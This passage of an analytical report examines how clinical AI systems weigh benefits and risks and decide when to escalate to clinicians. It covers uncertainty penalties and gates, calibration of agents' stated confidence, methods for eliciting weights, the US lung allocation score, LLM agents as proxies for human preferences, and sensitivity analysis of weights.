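The value of a review also depends on what the reviewer can find out. Patient C has the same possible risks as B, but only a genetic test that nobody can order would show which risk C has. Reviewing C's case therefore lowers utility by 0.3 without changing the decision. Clinicians reviewing B's case might recognise the high risk only some of the time and renew otherwise. The review is then worthwhile only if they recognise the high risk in at least 47% of the cases where it is present.

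If a recent creatinine result would settle the question for a patient on metformin, the assistant should request it before escalating, because a test result may cost less than a clinician's time. Zikos and colleagues include this step in their untested design. When epistemic uncertainty is high and inputs are missing, the system requests the missing data. When aleatoric uncertainty is high but the inputs are complete and the model's explanation is stable, the system tells the clinician that the uncertainty is irreducible and suppresses further tests. When there are too few measurements over time to show a trend, it waits for more. But a complete record doesn't prove that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, because the model may have seen few patients with the same combination of drugs.

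### Other arguments for a penalty

Some people dislike unknown probabilities in themselves. Many would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this preference famous in 1961. Someone who shares it might prefer renewing for A to renewing for B, and a penalty on uncertainty would express that preference.

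But the patient, who bears the consequences, may not share the designer's attitude. Declining to renew a prescription also has unknown risks, since a patient who stops taking a blood-pressure drug may or may not have a stroke. A penalty that applies only to renewing therefore favours declining without justification.

Kiyani and colleagues defend a different kind of caution, for people who want to be fairly sure of avoiding a bad result even if the average result is worse. Such a person judges an action by the utility it will reach with a high probability, such as 98%. They prove that conformal sets are the right way to represent uncertainty for this goal. The best rule is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad.

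The rule was tested on chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. The possible actions were doing nothing, giving antibiotics, quarantining the patient and testing further, with utilities from 0 to 10. When the set of possible diagnoses is "normal or COVID-19", doing nothing could have a utility of 0 but testing has a utility of at least 4, so the rule chooses testing. Maximising expected utility led to no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The rule cut this to below 10% and reduced average utility by less than 5%.

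ChatGPT generated both the utilities and their clinical justification. Kiyani and colleagues call the matrix a proof of concept and argue that any reasonable alternative would reproduce their findings. But the scores probably explain some of the contrast. Doing nothing scores 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while testing scores 4 and 8 respectively. If the patient is either healthy or has COVID-19, doing nothing has a higher expected utility than testing even when the chance of COVID-19 is 42%.

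Anyone who finds that unacceptable thinks the matrix understates the harm of missing a case. Changing the score for an untreated COVID-19 patient from 0 to −50 would lower the highest acceptable chance to about 9%, without any special adjustment for uncertainty.

The cautious goal can also leave out severe harms if they are unlikely. Suppose the renewal assistant scores each action by the highest utility that the action has at least a 95% chance of reaching, then chooses the action with the highest score. A renewal with a 4% chance of harm then scores +1, whether the harm is dizziness or death.

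A designer may also want to penalize uncertainty because the model's probabilities are less trustworthy when uncertainty is high. The designer can check this against outcome data. Suppose renewals with a predicted 2% risk of harm cause harm in 2% of cases when several models agree and in 5% when they disagree. The assistant should then use 5% when the models disagree, which lowers the expected utility of those renewals from 0.58 to −0.05. A fixed penalty of 0.63 would have the same effect at this predicted risk but could be too large or too small at others.

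Hauke and colleagues similarly used uncertainty as an extra input for predicting the X-ray model's errors. The model's prediction alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the dropout spread raised this to 0.77, a small but statistically clear improvement. Such corrections also need past outcomes, which don't exist for a drug the assistant has never handled. This is a good reason to send requests for such a drug to a clinician, but it gives the designer no basis for choosing the size of a penalty.

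### Penalty, gate or expected gain

The table compares three designs on four patients, with uncertainty measured as the standard deviation of each patient's possible risks. The penalty design subtracts three times the standard deviation from the expected utility of renewing and escalates if the result is below 0. The gate design escalates whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.05, whatever the expected utility. The gain design escalates when review has a higher expected utility than acting alone. The weight of 3 and the limit of 0.05 are illustrative.

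| Patient | Possible risks | Can review tell them apart? | Renewing | Review, after cost | Penalty | Gate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | nothing to learn | 0.16 | −0.14 | renew | renew | renew |
| B | 0 (80%) or 0.2 (20%) | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 | escalate | escalate | escalate |
| C | 0 (80%) or 0.2 (20%) | no | 0.16 | −0.14 | escalate | escalate | renew |
| D | 0 (90%) or 0.2 (10%) | yes | 0.58 | 0.60 | renew | escalate | escalate |

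The penalty lets D through because the high expected utility of renewing outweighs the uncertainty, although review would be slightly better. Under the gate, high expected utility can't offset uncertainty. Both designs escalate C, even though the clinician can't resolve its uncertainty. The gain design avoids this mistake, but it requires an estimate of what clinicians would find and do. Lin and colleagues call a similar quantity the "intervention advantage" and argue that it matters more than the probability that an agent's task will fail. A hospital could estimate the gain by sending a random sample of cases to review, whatever their scores, and recording how often the clinicians changed the decision and whether the change was right.

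An uncertainty threshold is useful only if the uncertainty measure adds information to the predicted risk. CURA's measure adds none because it depends only on the average predicted risk. It is the entropy of that risk, rescaled so that it is 0 when the risk is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when the risk is 0.5. Below 0.5, a threshold on entropy is therefore equivalent to a threshold on risk. Above 0.5, entropy falls as risk rises, so higher-risk patients are less likely to exceed the threshold. A patient with a 95% risk of dying has the same uncertainty as one with a 5% risk.

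Wang and colleagues suggest that a model could manage the least uncertain patients automatically while doctors review the others. As a safety test, they measured "false reassurance", the share of patients with a bad outcome whose uncertainty and predicted risk were both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five outcomes. But the uncertainty measure, entropy, falls below 0.1 only when the predicted risk is below about 1.3% or above 98.7%, so the test counts only patients with predicted risks below about 1.3%. A model that predicted a 5% risk of death within seven days for everyone would have a false reassurance rate of zero, while one that predicted the true average of 0.88% for everyone would have a rate of 100%. CURA's low rates may therefore be partly due to inflated risk predictions.

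A second comparison depends only on how the methods rank patients and is more convincing. When each method automated decisions for the same share of patients, CURA missed fewer deaths across most of the range of shares.

A sensible start for the renewal assistant is to correct the predicted risk where past outcomes allow it and to use a gate for drugs and patients with too little data. The designer can replace the gate with an estimate of expected gain once enough reviews have accumulated.

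### Presenting uncertainty to an agent

Ordinary code can apply any of these rules exactly, but some systems instead give the uncertainty to a language-model agent and let it decide whether to escalate. Hauke and colleagues tested how well this works in a 2 × 2 experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1 and 500 chest X-ray cases. The agent received the X-ray model's prediction either alone or with its dropout spread. This information came either as raw numbers or as a flag marking each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". The rest of the prompt was identical. For each of the eight findings, the agent had to accept the model's result or order a further step, such as a second reading by a radiologist.

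The agent escalated 63% of the model's errors when it received raw predictions and uncertainty, and 79% when it received a flag based on the same information. The flag also raised this share by 11 percentage points when it was based on the prediction alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from the format and did not require a measure of uncertainty.

Among findings with above-median uncertainty, the agent accepted a wrong result in 8.5% of cases with raw numbers and 2.7% with the flag. It also escalated more of these findings with the flag, 84% compared with 66%. If the agent had chosen the extra escalations at random, the share of accepted errors would still have fallen to about 4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from escalating more often, and the rest from better choices of which cases to escalate.

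A statistical model produced the flag by combining the prediction with its uncertainty. The flag's cut-off weighted catching errors and passing correct results equally, so a hospital that considers a missed error worse than an unnecessary review would need a different one. The X-rays came from a single institution, GPT-5.1 also wrote the clinicians' request notes, and no clinician judged the agent's decisions. Still, the result supports doing the arithmetic in code and giving the agent a clear instruction.

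### A gate on stated confidence

In the surgical monitoring design by Pylarinou and colleagues, each agent ends its reasoning with an estimate of its own confidence between 0 and 1, and a value below 0.75 sends the case to a clinician. If the number is missing, the software treats it as 0 and escalates. It also escalates if the agent reports that the case is unlike anything in its training. Some actions, including changes to the surgical plan, need a clinician's approval at any level of confidence.

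An agent may revise its reasoning up to twice, and it can stop once its confidence reaches 0.75 and it finds no factual errors. This gives a low-confidence case several chances to pass. Because the revisions may improve the reasoning or only raise the confidence score, any calibration should use the confidence after revision.

Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be overconfident and call for calibration before clinical use. They propose two statistical methods, using data from 94 patients. Isotonic regression would compare the agent's stated confidence with how often it was right, and Platt scaling would compare it with whether the patient deteriorated within six hours. The paper presents both as ways to correct the confidence score, but Platt scaling would estimate the patient's risk of deterioration, while the gate needs the probability that the agent is right.

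Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 in each of 100 assessments and correctly predicts which 95 patients will remain stable and which five will deteriorate. Calibration against accuracy would raise its confidence to about 1, but calibration against deterioration would lower it to about 0.05, so the gate would send all 100 cases to a clinician. Suppose instead that the agent predicts all 100 patients will remain stable, but 80 deteriorate. Calibration against deterioration would then give a confidence of about 0.8, which is enough to pass the gate even though the agent was wrong 80 times.

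The proposal then sets the cut-off by treating a missed escalation as three times as bad as an unnecessary one. If the confidence score equalled the probability that no clinician is needed, this weighting would give a cut-off of exactly 0.75, the same as the default. But neither method estimates that probability. An agent can be right about deterioration and still recommend the wrong treatment, and a clinician may be unable to improve on a wrong prediction. To calibrate the gate for deciding when a clinician is needed, the researchers would need cases in which clinicians recorded whether their input was necessary.

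## Setting the weights from clinical priorities

The renewal assistant's score of −20 for a harmful renewal is invented. A real designer would have to get this number from someone, and with only two outcomes, it is enough to ask a clinician what chance of harm would make renewing no better than declining. If that chance is *p* and the weight on harm is *h*, then 1 − p = p × h, so h = (1 − p)/p. An answer of 2% implies a weight of 49, and an answer of 10% implies a weight of 9. The example's weight of 20 corresponds to about 4.8%.

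Most scores have more than two outcomes and need a more elaborate method. Four common methods are direct rating, swing weighting, pairwise comparison and discrete choice experiments. To illustrate all four, suppose the blood thinners available to a patient with an irregular heartbeat differ in the yearly risks of stroke (2% to 6%) and major bleeding (1% to 5%), and in inconvenience (from a daily pill to a pill plus frequent blood tests).

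### Direct rating

In direct rating, each person scores the importance of every criterion separately, often from 1 to 10, and the designer divides each score by the total. Someone who gives stroke 10, bleeding 9 and inconvenience 6 gets weights of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24.

The method takes minutes, but nothing discourages people from rating everything highly, so the weights tend to be similar. The question also doesn't specify how much each risk would change. Few people would call bleeding more important than stroke, but many would accept a slightly higher risk of stroke for a much lower risk of bleeding.

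Some designers ask people to divide 100 points among the criteria instead. This forces a choice between criteria but still doesn't specify amounts, and the answers can differ widely. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* (Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker, 2018), a review of methods for valuing drugs for rare diseases, describes a workshop in which 20 people with health-care backgrounds did this in small groups. One group gave a drug's therapeutic effect 5 points and another gave it 60.

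### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks people to compare improvements of a stated size. The designer asks them to imagine an option that is worst on every criterion, with a 6% risk of stroke, a 5% risk of bleeding and frequent blood tests. They choose the criterion they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. If they choose stroke, that improvement gets 100 points, and they score the other improvements relative to it. They might give 60 points to reducing the risk of bleeding from 5% to 1% and 20 to ending the blood tests. Dividing each score by the total of 180 gives the weights.

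Suppose the service stops offering the drugs that cause the most bleeding, so that the bleeding risk ranges only from 1% to 3%. The improvement from worst to best is now half as large, and the same people give it 30 points.

| Criterion | Points, full bleeding range | Weight | Points, half the range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke (2% to 6%) | 100 | 0.56 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Bleeding (1% to 5%, then 1% to 3%) | 60 | 0.33 | 30 | 0.20 |
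| Inconvenience | 20 | 0.11 | 20 | 0.13 |

All three weights have changed even though everyone's values are the same. In both cases, each percentage point of bleeding risk is worth 15 points and each percentage point of stroke risk is worth 25. A weight is therefore meaningful only together with its range.

A designer who rescales the bleeding term to the new range but keeps the old weights doubles the penalty for each percentage point of bleeding risk. Suppose drug P has a 2% risk of stroke and a 3% risk of bleeding, while drug Q has risks of 3.5% and 1%, and both are equally convenient. P should rank first, because its advantage on stroke is worth 37.5 points and Q's advantage on bleeding is worth 30. With the outdated weight, Q's advantage counts for 60 points and Q ranks first. Adding a hard limit can cause the same error, because a rule that excludes patients with a high bleeding risk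 also narrows the bleeding range.

Swing weighting fails when people ignore the ranges and judge importance in general, which the wording of the questions can encourage. Son, Kwon and colleagues (2022) used the method to compare four vaccines in *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*. They asked 22 Korean professionals (16 physicians and six employees of companies working on COVID-19 vaccines) to pick the most important benefit and judge the importance of the other criteria relative to it. The paper describes these questions without mentioning ranges. If the questionnaire also left them out, the exercise was closer to direct rating with a fixed reference point.

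The three benefits received a total weight of 0.61 and the two risks 0.39. Moderna's vaccine ranked first on the evidence from before approval. AstraZeneca's would have ranked first if the total weight on benefits had been 0.56 or less, so a modest misunderstanding of the question could have changed the top-ranked vaccine.

### Pairwise comparison

In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare two criteria at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (strongly preferred). Someone might rate stroke as 2 times as important as bleeding, bleeding as 3 times as important as inconvenience, and stroke as 6 times as important as inconvenience. These ratings are consistent, because 2 × 3 = 6, and they give weights of 0.60 for stroke, 0.30 for bleeding and 0.10 for inconvenience.

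People's answers often conflict. If the same person rated stroke as only 2 times as important as inconvenience, the standard calculation would give compromise weights of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17. The consistency ratio compares the amount of conflict with that expected from random answers, and analysts usually want it below 0.1. This check is the method's main attraction, since direct rating has no equivalent. But people can give perfectly consistent answers while still judging importance in the abstract, without any ranges in mind.

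The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from three for three criteria to 91 for 14. In a Dutch study that Baran-Kooiker and colleagues summarise, health economics students used the method to weight nine criteria for reimbursing drugs for rare diseases. They found the survey difficult, and their consistency ratios were poor.

### Discrete choice experiments

A discrete choice experiment never asks about importance. It presents two or more hypothetical treatments with different stroke risks, bleeding risks and inconvenience, and each person chooses one. After many such choices from many people, a statistical model works out which weights best explain them. In the simplest version, the log-odds of choosing treatment A over treatment B are:

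log-odds = b_S × (stroke risk avoided) + b_B × (bleeding risk avoided) + b_I × (inconvenience avoided)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. The amounts avoided are A's advantages over B, and are negative where A is worse. If the estimates are 0.5 for b_S and 0.3 for b_B per percentage point, people will on average accept about 1.7 extra points of bleeding risk to avoid one point of stroke risk. Multiplying each coefficient by its range of four points gives 2.0 and 1.2, the same 100-to-60 ratio as in the swing example.

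Every option states its risks, so respondents see the amounts. They may still take shortcuts, such as always choosing the lowest stroke risk or the first option on the page, and a shortcut can appear in the model as a strong preference. The basic model also estimates average preferences, which may fit few individual patients.

Cost is another obstacle. Smith, van Til and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment*, interviewed people at 20 drug and device companies. One interviewee said that companies typically leave such assessments until phase 3 trials, when the budget is large enough to pay for a preference study. A clinic building a renewal assistant would have much less money.

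### How much the method matters

Researchers can't test these methods against the true weights, because nobody knows what those are. They can only check whether the methods agree.

Baran-Kooiker and colleagues asked 25 health-care decision makers in Russia to weight ten criteria for judging drugs for rare diseases. Each person was interviewed twice, seven days apart, using both direct rating and swing weighting. Direct rating ranked whether the disease already had a treatment as the most important criterion and the burden on caregivers as the least, while swing weighting put the drug's effect on life expectancy first and the likelihood of side effects last. The swing weights were also further apart.

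Some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency between interviews. But the change at the bottom of the list makes sense if the drugs differed little in how often they caused side effects. People can care a great deal about side effects and still give few points to a small reduction in them.

van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Does technique matter*, found less disagreement between methods, at least for groups. Sixty Dutch and Canadian students weighted 14 criteria for funding a health innovation. Each used a five-point rating scale and one other method, such as pairwise comparison or dividing points. The researchers then applied the weights to existing performance scores to calculate an innovation's value. Whichever method they used, the average was between 45% and 47% of the maximum.

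Individual results varied widely around the averages. With weights from pairwise comparison, the innovation's value ranged from 38% to 59% depending on the student. Each student's two sets of weights agreed only moderately, with average correlations between 0.43 and 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The choice of method therefore matters less when a designer averages the answers of a large panel than when the designer relies on two or three senior clinicians.

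Van Til and colleagues preferred pairwise comparison because it separated the criteria most clearly. With this method, the average gap between a student's highest and lowest weights was 0.156, compared with 0.091 on the rating scale. A wider gap doesn't mean the weights are more accurate, because a method that exaggerated everyone's preferences would also produce one. The study did not include swing weighting or discrete choice experiments. It also valued an innovation on its own scale, which is a weaker test than checking whether the weights change the ranking of two close competitors.

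Most comparisons of drug benefits and risks use swing weighting. Su, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis*, reviewed studies published up to June 2022 and found it in 18 of 22 benefit-risk analyses. The analytic hierarchy process was more common in studies with special purposes, at 10 of 22. In the company interviews by Smith and colleagues, swing weighting and discrete choice experiments were the most frequently mentioned elicitation methods. Popularity mainly shows that a method is practical. The better reason to use swing weighting for a composite score is that people set the weights by comparing changes over the same ranges that the formula uses.

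### Whose priorities count

Even with a careful method, different people set different weights, and some of the differences follow their roles. Baran-Kooiker and colleagues summarise an Italian study of a lymphoma drug in which patients and clinicians ranked economic criteria among the five least important. Payers favoured drugs that cost less than the alternative, had good evidence and served patients with few other options. In a separate European pilot, patient representatives gave the daily lives of patients and carers more weight than clinical and economic experts did.

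Averaging these groups' weights would produce a set that none of them holds, and the result would depend on how many people from each group attended. The panel that weighted the COVID-19 vaccines included no patients or members of the public, and more than a quarter of its members worked for companies in the field.

A designer can instead divide the questions among the people who bear the consequences. For the renewal assistant, patients are best placed to judge how bad a spell of dizziness is compared with a month without treatment. Clinicians can describe what a bleed usually involves, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how much a patient should mind one. The burden of a review, −0.3 in the example, falls mainly on clinicians and whoever pays them. The public has the strongest claim to decide when one patient's gain is another's loss, as with donated organs.

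### The United States lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, has used a composite score of up to 100 points for lungs since March 2023.

| Goal | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list (medical urgency) | 25 |
| Survival for five years after the transplant | 25 |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 20 |
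| Priority for past living donors | 5 |
| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity, which make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Efficient placement of the organ | 10 |

An older score, introduced in 2005, considered only survival over one year and counted expected survival without a transplant twice as heavily as expected survival with one. It ranked patients within groups defined by other factors, including distance and blood type, so a patient just outside a boundary could rank below a much less urgent patient inside it. The new score replaced those boundaries with points, so somebody had to decide how many points each factor was worth.

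The network's lung committee invited patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the goals in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process. Analysts also worked out which priorities the existing rules implied. The committee then simulated how different weights would affect deaths on the waiting list and access for groups such as children. The final weights were a negotiated policy choice informed by all of this evidence, not just the pairwise comparisons.

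Readers can be misled if they treat the points in the table as shares of influence. Every child gets the full 20 points for age and every adult gets none, so those points never separate two adults. The five points for past donors also don't separate two people who have never donated. Two adults who have never donated can therefore differ on only 75 points, and urgency accounts for a third of those, rather than a quarter of the full 100.

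The first weakness to appear involved blood type. Patients with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, whereas other patients can receive type O lungs as well as their own type. After the change, type O patients received fewer transplants than expected, because the points for blood type did not make up for the protection the old boundaries had given them. In September 2023, about six months after the launch, the network gave type O patients more points.

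The network's early monitoring otherwise found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, though lungs travelled farther. Other aspects of transplantation were changing at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this came from the weights. The correction for type O patients is stronger evidence for publishing the weights and checking results by group, because the network could identify the faulty term and fix it.

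### Weights that the clinician sets for each patient

Fixed weights suit the allocation of scarce organs, because patients must compete under the same rules. The choice of an antidepressant mainly affects one person, so the weights could change with each patient. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care physicians.

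Each physician considered three hypothetical patients, with mild, moderate and severe depression, and chose among five antidepressants. The software displayed each drug's probability of remission and its risks of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. The researchers had set these probabilities in advance from the literature and expert opinion, without using a predictive model.

The physicians used a different version of the software for each patient, in random order. One displayed only the probabilities and left the weighing to the physician. Another ranked the drugs using weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for that patient. The third let physicians set the weights themselves with sliders, and the ranking changed as they moved them.

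| Version | Usefulness, out of 5 | Changed first choice | Reported a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 3.27 | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Weights set by experts | 3.41 | 15.8% | 36.4% |
| Weights set by the physician | 4.18 | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Physicians rated the version with sliders as more useful than either alternative, and the differences were statistically significant. However, the researchers used a test meant for separate groups, and the same 22 people had rated all three versions. Physicians spent about six minutes with the sliders and slightly less with the expert weights, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

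The figures for changed choices are much weaker. The software recorded a first choice in only 56 of the 66 cases, and the percentages fit 6 changes out of 18 with the sliders, 3 out of 19 with the expert weights and 5 out of 19 with the bare probabilities. Three physicians therefore account for the difference between the sliders and the expert weights. Kleinerman and colleagues report no significance test for it.

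The physicians' reports don't match the record either. With the sliders, 13 of the 22 reported changing their choice. Even if all four physicians with no recorded first choice had changed, the total number of changes would be only 10. Some may have thought they were being asked whether the software had influenced them.

The study also could not show whether the changed prescriptions were better, because its patients were invented and could not express preferences. Kleinerman and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the single panel of experts, and note that a weighted sum can't represent a physician who finds a side effect unacceptable above a certain risk.

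The sliders also have the range problem. For the patient with moderate depression, the chance of remission varies only from 39% to 46% across the five drugs, while the risk of weight gain varies from 1.2% to 50%. Suppose a physician gives remission twice the weight of weight gain. If the software scales both terms from 0% to 100%, one percentage point of remission offsets two of weight gain. If it scales each term to its range among the five drugs, one point of remission offsets about 14. A physician who sees only a slider marked "importance" can't tell which trade-off applies.

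When a renewal assistant acts alone, no clinician is present to adjust the weights with a slider. The assistant could use stored weights that the patient chose at an earlier appointment, as long as the clinic recorded the ranges the patient was shown and asked again when those ranges or the patient's circumstances changed.

### Language-model agents as a source of weights

Asking people for weights is slow, so some researchers have asked language models to answer in their place. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, examined whether weights obtained this way are stable enough to use. They tested Qwen3.5 models on both stated weights and weights inferred from choices.

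To produce the stated weights, three agents played a clinic's intake worker, provider and scheduler, and each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. At first the ratings looked sensible. The agents raised their ratings for waiting time by 0.5 to 0.7 points when the clinic's description gave a waiting time 25 to 40 minutes longer. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition, the agent also gave more weight than the other two did to the criterion associated with its role.

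The agents then saw one another's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. When they exchanged only numbers, the expected difference between roles remained clear in three of the 12 combinations and reversed in six. When they also exchanged arguments, it remained clear in one and reversed in three. Averaging the ratings step by step preserved the order of the roles, as it must mathematically. Discussion therefore removed much of the variety that the separate roles were meant to provide.

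To turn the ratings into weights, the researchers also had to set reference amounts. They chose 120 minutes for waiting and 60 minutes for idle time and overtime, so when the ratings were equal, one minute of overtime counted as much as two minutes of waiting. Boresta and colleagues point out that the chosen schedule depends on these amounts as well as on the ratings.

The researchers derived the inferred weights by having agents play a patient, a physician and an operations manager and choose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option gave an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. In every pair, one option had a shorter wait and the other had fewer opening hours. The researchers fitted a choice model like the one used in discrete choice experiments, with an extra term for which option came first. This resembles inferring a model's priorities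 from its triage decisions, except that the choices here were artificial.

The order of the options strongly affected the choices. The equation fitted to the smaller model's choices predicted the first option in every new comparison and was right 85% to 90% of the time. In 30 test choices where one option was better on both counts, the smaller model picked the worse option six times, always when the worse option came first. The larger model avoided that mistake but still chose the first option in 69% to 82% of the new comparisons. When the researchers reversed the order, the patient and physician agents chose the same option in only about a third of pairs, and the operations agent did so in 61%.

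Knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved predictions for only two of the six combinations of model and role, the larger model's patient and operations agents. Their weights on waiting time were 0.75 and 0.64 respectively. Waiting time in the study ranged over 15 minutes and opening time over 63 hours a week, so a weight of 0.64 means keeping the unit open for about seven and a half more hours a week to save one minute of average waiting. An operations manager could judge whether that trade-off is reasonable more easily than they could judge the weight itself.

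The study can't show whether stated or inferred weights are more reliable, because the two tasks used different problems and different model sizes. It also tested only one family of models and didn't compare the agents with real patients, clinicians or managers. Before using such weights, a hospital would need to give its own patients and staff the same choices, in both orders, and check whether their answers matched the agents'.

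## Testing whether the weights are arbitrary

Weights vary with whom a designer asks and how. The arbitrariness objection is that several sets of weights are equally defensible, that they lead to different decisions about the same patient, and that no patient data can show which set is right. It applies equally to utilities, such as those ChatGPT wrote for the chest X-ray study. The objection fails if every defensible set leads to the same decisions, or if data could identify the best one.

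### The objection applied to a ward score

The surgical-ward agent designed by Subaharan and colleagues calculates its concern about a patient as follows:

E = 0.4 × (1 − stability) + 0.4 × urgency + 0.2 × (1 − control margin)

Control margin is the patient's remaining reserve, and the agent escalates when E reaches 0.6. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a hypothetical patient with stability 0.2, urgency 0.4 and control margin 0.5 scores 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.10, or 0.58, so the agent does not escalate. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same patient scores 0.62 and the agent escalates. Subaharan and colleagues weight instability and urgency equally because both are central to acute deterioration. That is a reason to weight both above control margin, but not a reason to choose 0.4 and 0.4 over 0.5 and 0.3.

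However, the version of the agent without memory could never give a patient these values. It calculates stability and urgency from the same four vital signs, so instability (1 − stability) and urgency never differ by more than 0.1. In this version, a patient with low blood pressure, low oxygen saturation and an abnormal mental state scores exactly 0.60 with the published weights, which is enough to escalate, but 0.59 with the alternative set.

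This version uses six yes-or-no signs: the four vital signs, mental state and urine output. They can occur in 64 combinations, few enough to check them all.

| Weights on instability, urgency and loss of reserve | Combinations that escalate | Decisions that differ from the published rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (published) | 22 | none |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 19 | 3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 16 | 10 |

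Moving 0.1 of weight from urgency to instability changes no score by more than 0.01, and the three affected combinations all score exactly 0.60 under the published rule. Moving weight to reserve has a larger effect. The score for a patient with low blood pressure, low oxygen and fast breathing but no loss of reserve drops from 0.68 to 0.51, so the agent no longer escalates. The score for a patient with low oxygen, fast breathing, an abnormal mental state and falling urine output rises from 0.56 to 0.62, so the agent now escalates. These counts are not shares of patients, because some combinations are much more common than others. They show that the designer should worry more about the balance between vital signs and reserve than about the balance between instability and urgency.

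### When equal weights are good enough

The best-known reply to the objection is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights have not been fitted to data to give the best predictions. Equal weights are the simplest example. Dawes argued that such models often predict nearly as well as fitted ones, and better than experts' unaided judgement. A drawback of fitting is that the weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. On this view, a designer who picks the right predictors and knows whether each one should raise or lower the score does not need to worry much about the exact weights.

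The choice of weights matters least when the terms are positively correlated. Suppose two terms have equal spread, and one score weights them 0.5 and 0.5 while another weights them 0.8 and 0.2. If the correlation between the terms is 0.7, the two scores have a correlation of 0.97 and rank patients almost identically. The correlation between the scores falls to 0.86 if the terms are uncorrelated, and to 0.57 if the terms have a correlation of −0.7.

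Benefit and risk are often at the unfavourable end of this range. A stronger drug or a higher dose tends to do more good and more harm. The formula subtracts the harm, so the two terms move the score in opposite directions. Changing the weights can then reorder the treatments, even when the same change would hardly matter for a score that combines two signs of deterioration.

Dawes's models also predicted outcomes that researchers could later observe, such as students' academic success, so the researchers could compare sets of weights by accuracy. Nobody can observe the correct exchange rate between strokes prevented and bleeds caused. The ward score is closer to Dawes's case. If its purpose is to predict deterioration, a hospital could use past records to choose among the three sets of weights in the table. Subaharan and colleagues tested the agent only on synthetic patients. Even with a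 correlation of 0.97, some patients near the threshold would get a different decision.

### Varying one weight

The simplest test is to change one weight, adjust the others so they still add up to 1, and find the value at which the decision changes. For the invented ward patient, the decision changes when the weight on instability rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and the weight on urgency falls to 0.35. In the renewal example, a request with a 4% chance of harm has an expected utility of 0.16, which falls to zero when the weight on harm rises from 20 to 24. Clinicians can then discuss whether anyone would defend a weight of 24.

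Some published studies instead check whether a ranking stays the same after a change of about 20%, and treat it as evidence for the weights if it does. Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine*. They compared sinomenine, a plant-derived treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, with sinomenine plus conventional drugs, giving benefit a weight of 60% and risk 40%.

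| | Benefit score | Risk score (higher is safer) | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinomenine alone | 39 | 56 | 46 |
| Sinomenine with conventional drugs | 59 | 43 | 53 |

The ranking reverses only when the weight on benefit falls below 40%. Xiang and colleagues had set it at 60%, and they concluded that their weights were reasonable because the reversal took a change of more than 20 percentage points. But the combination ranks first at every weight on benefit from about 40% to 100%, so the test gives no reason to prefer 60% to 45% or 90%. It measures only how far the chosen weight is from the reversal. A starting weight of 50% would have produced the same ranking but failed the test, and 90% would have passed easily.

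The choice of weights matters here because each option is better on one count. With two-thirds of the weight on risk, sinomenine alone would score higher, by about 50 points to 48. Xiang and colleagues suggest that sinomenine alone may suit patients with liver disease.

In *Benefit-risk evaluation of Fuzheng Yiliu Decoction combined with chemotherapy*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared chemotherapy for lung cancer with and without a herbal decoction, weighting benefit at 75% and risk at 25%. The ranking did not change when they varied the weights by up to 20%, and they took this as support for the weights. But the combination scored higher on all five criteria, including safety, so any positive weights would have produced the same ranking. Its stability therefore does not show that the chosen weights were reasonable. The main reason to doubt the result is that the evidence came from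 six small trials with poorly reported methods.

Two sets of weights can also differ in how stable their results are. In *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*, E, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a placebo with rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that left the European market in 2009 over psychiatric side effects, including suicide. The researchers worked for its maker, Sanofi. Small changes to the weights from physicians and regulators altered the preferred treatment. The "lay" weights came from statisticians standing in for the public. With these weights, rimonabant scored higher and moderate changes made little difference, but that stability is no reason to prefer the lay weights.

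### Varying all the weights at once

Changing one weight at a time can miss a ranking reversal that occurs only when several weights change together. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis draws thousands of complete sets of weights at random, recalculates the ranking for each, and counts how often each option comes first. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes this as working backwards from the options to find the weights that would justify putting each one first.

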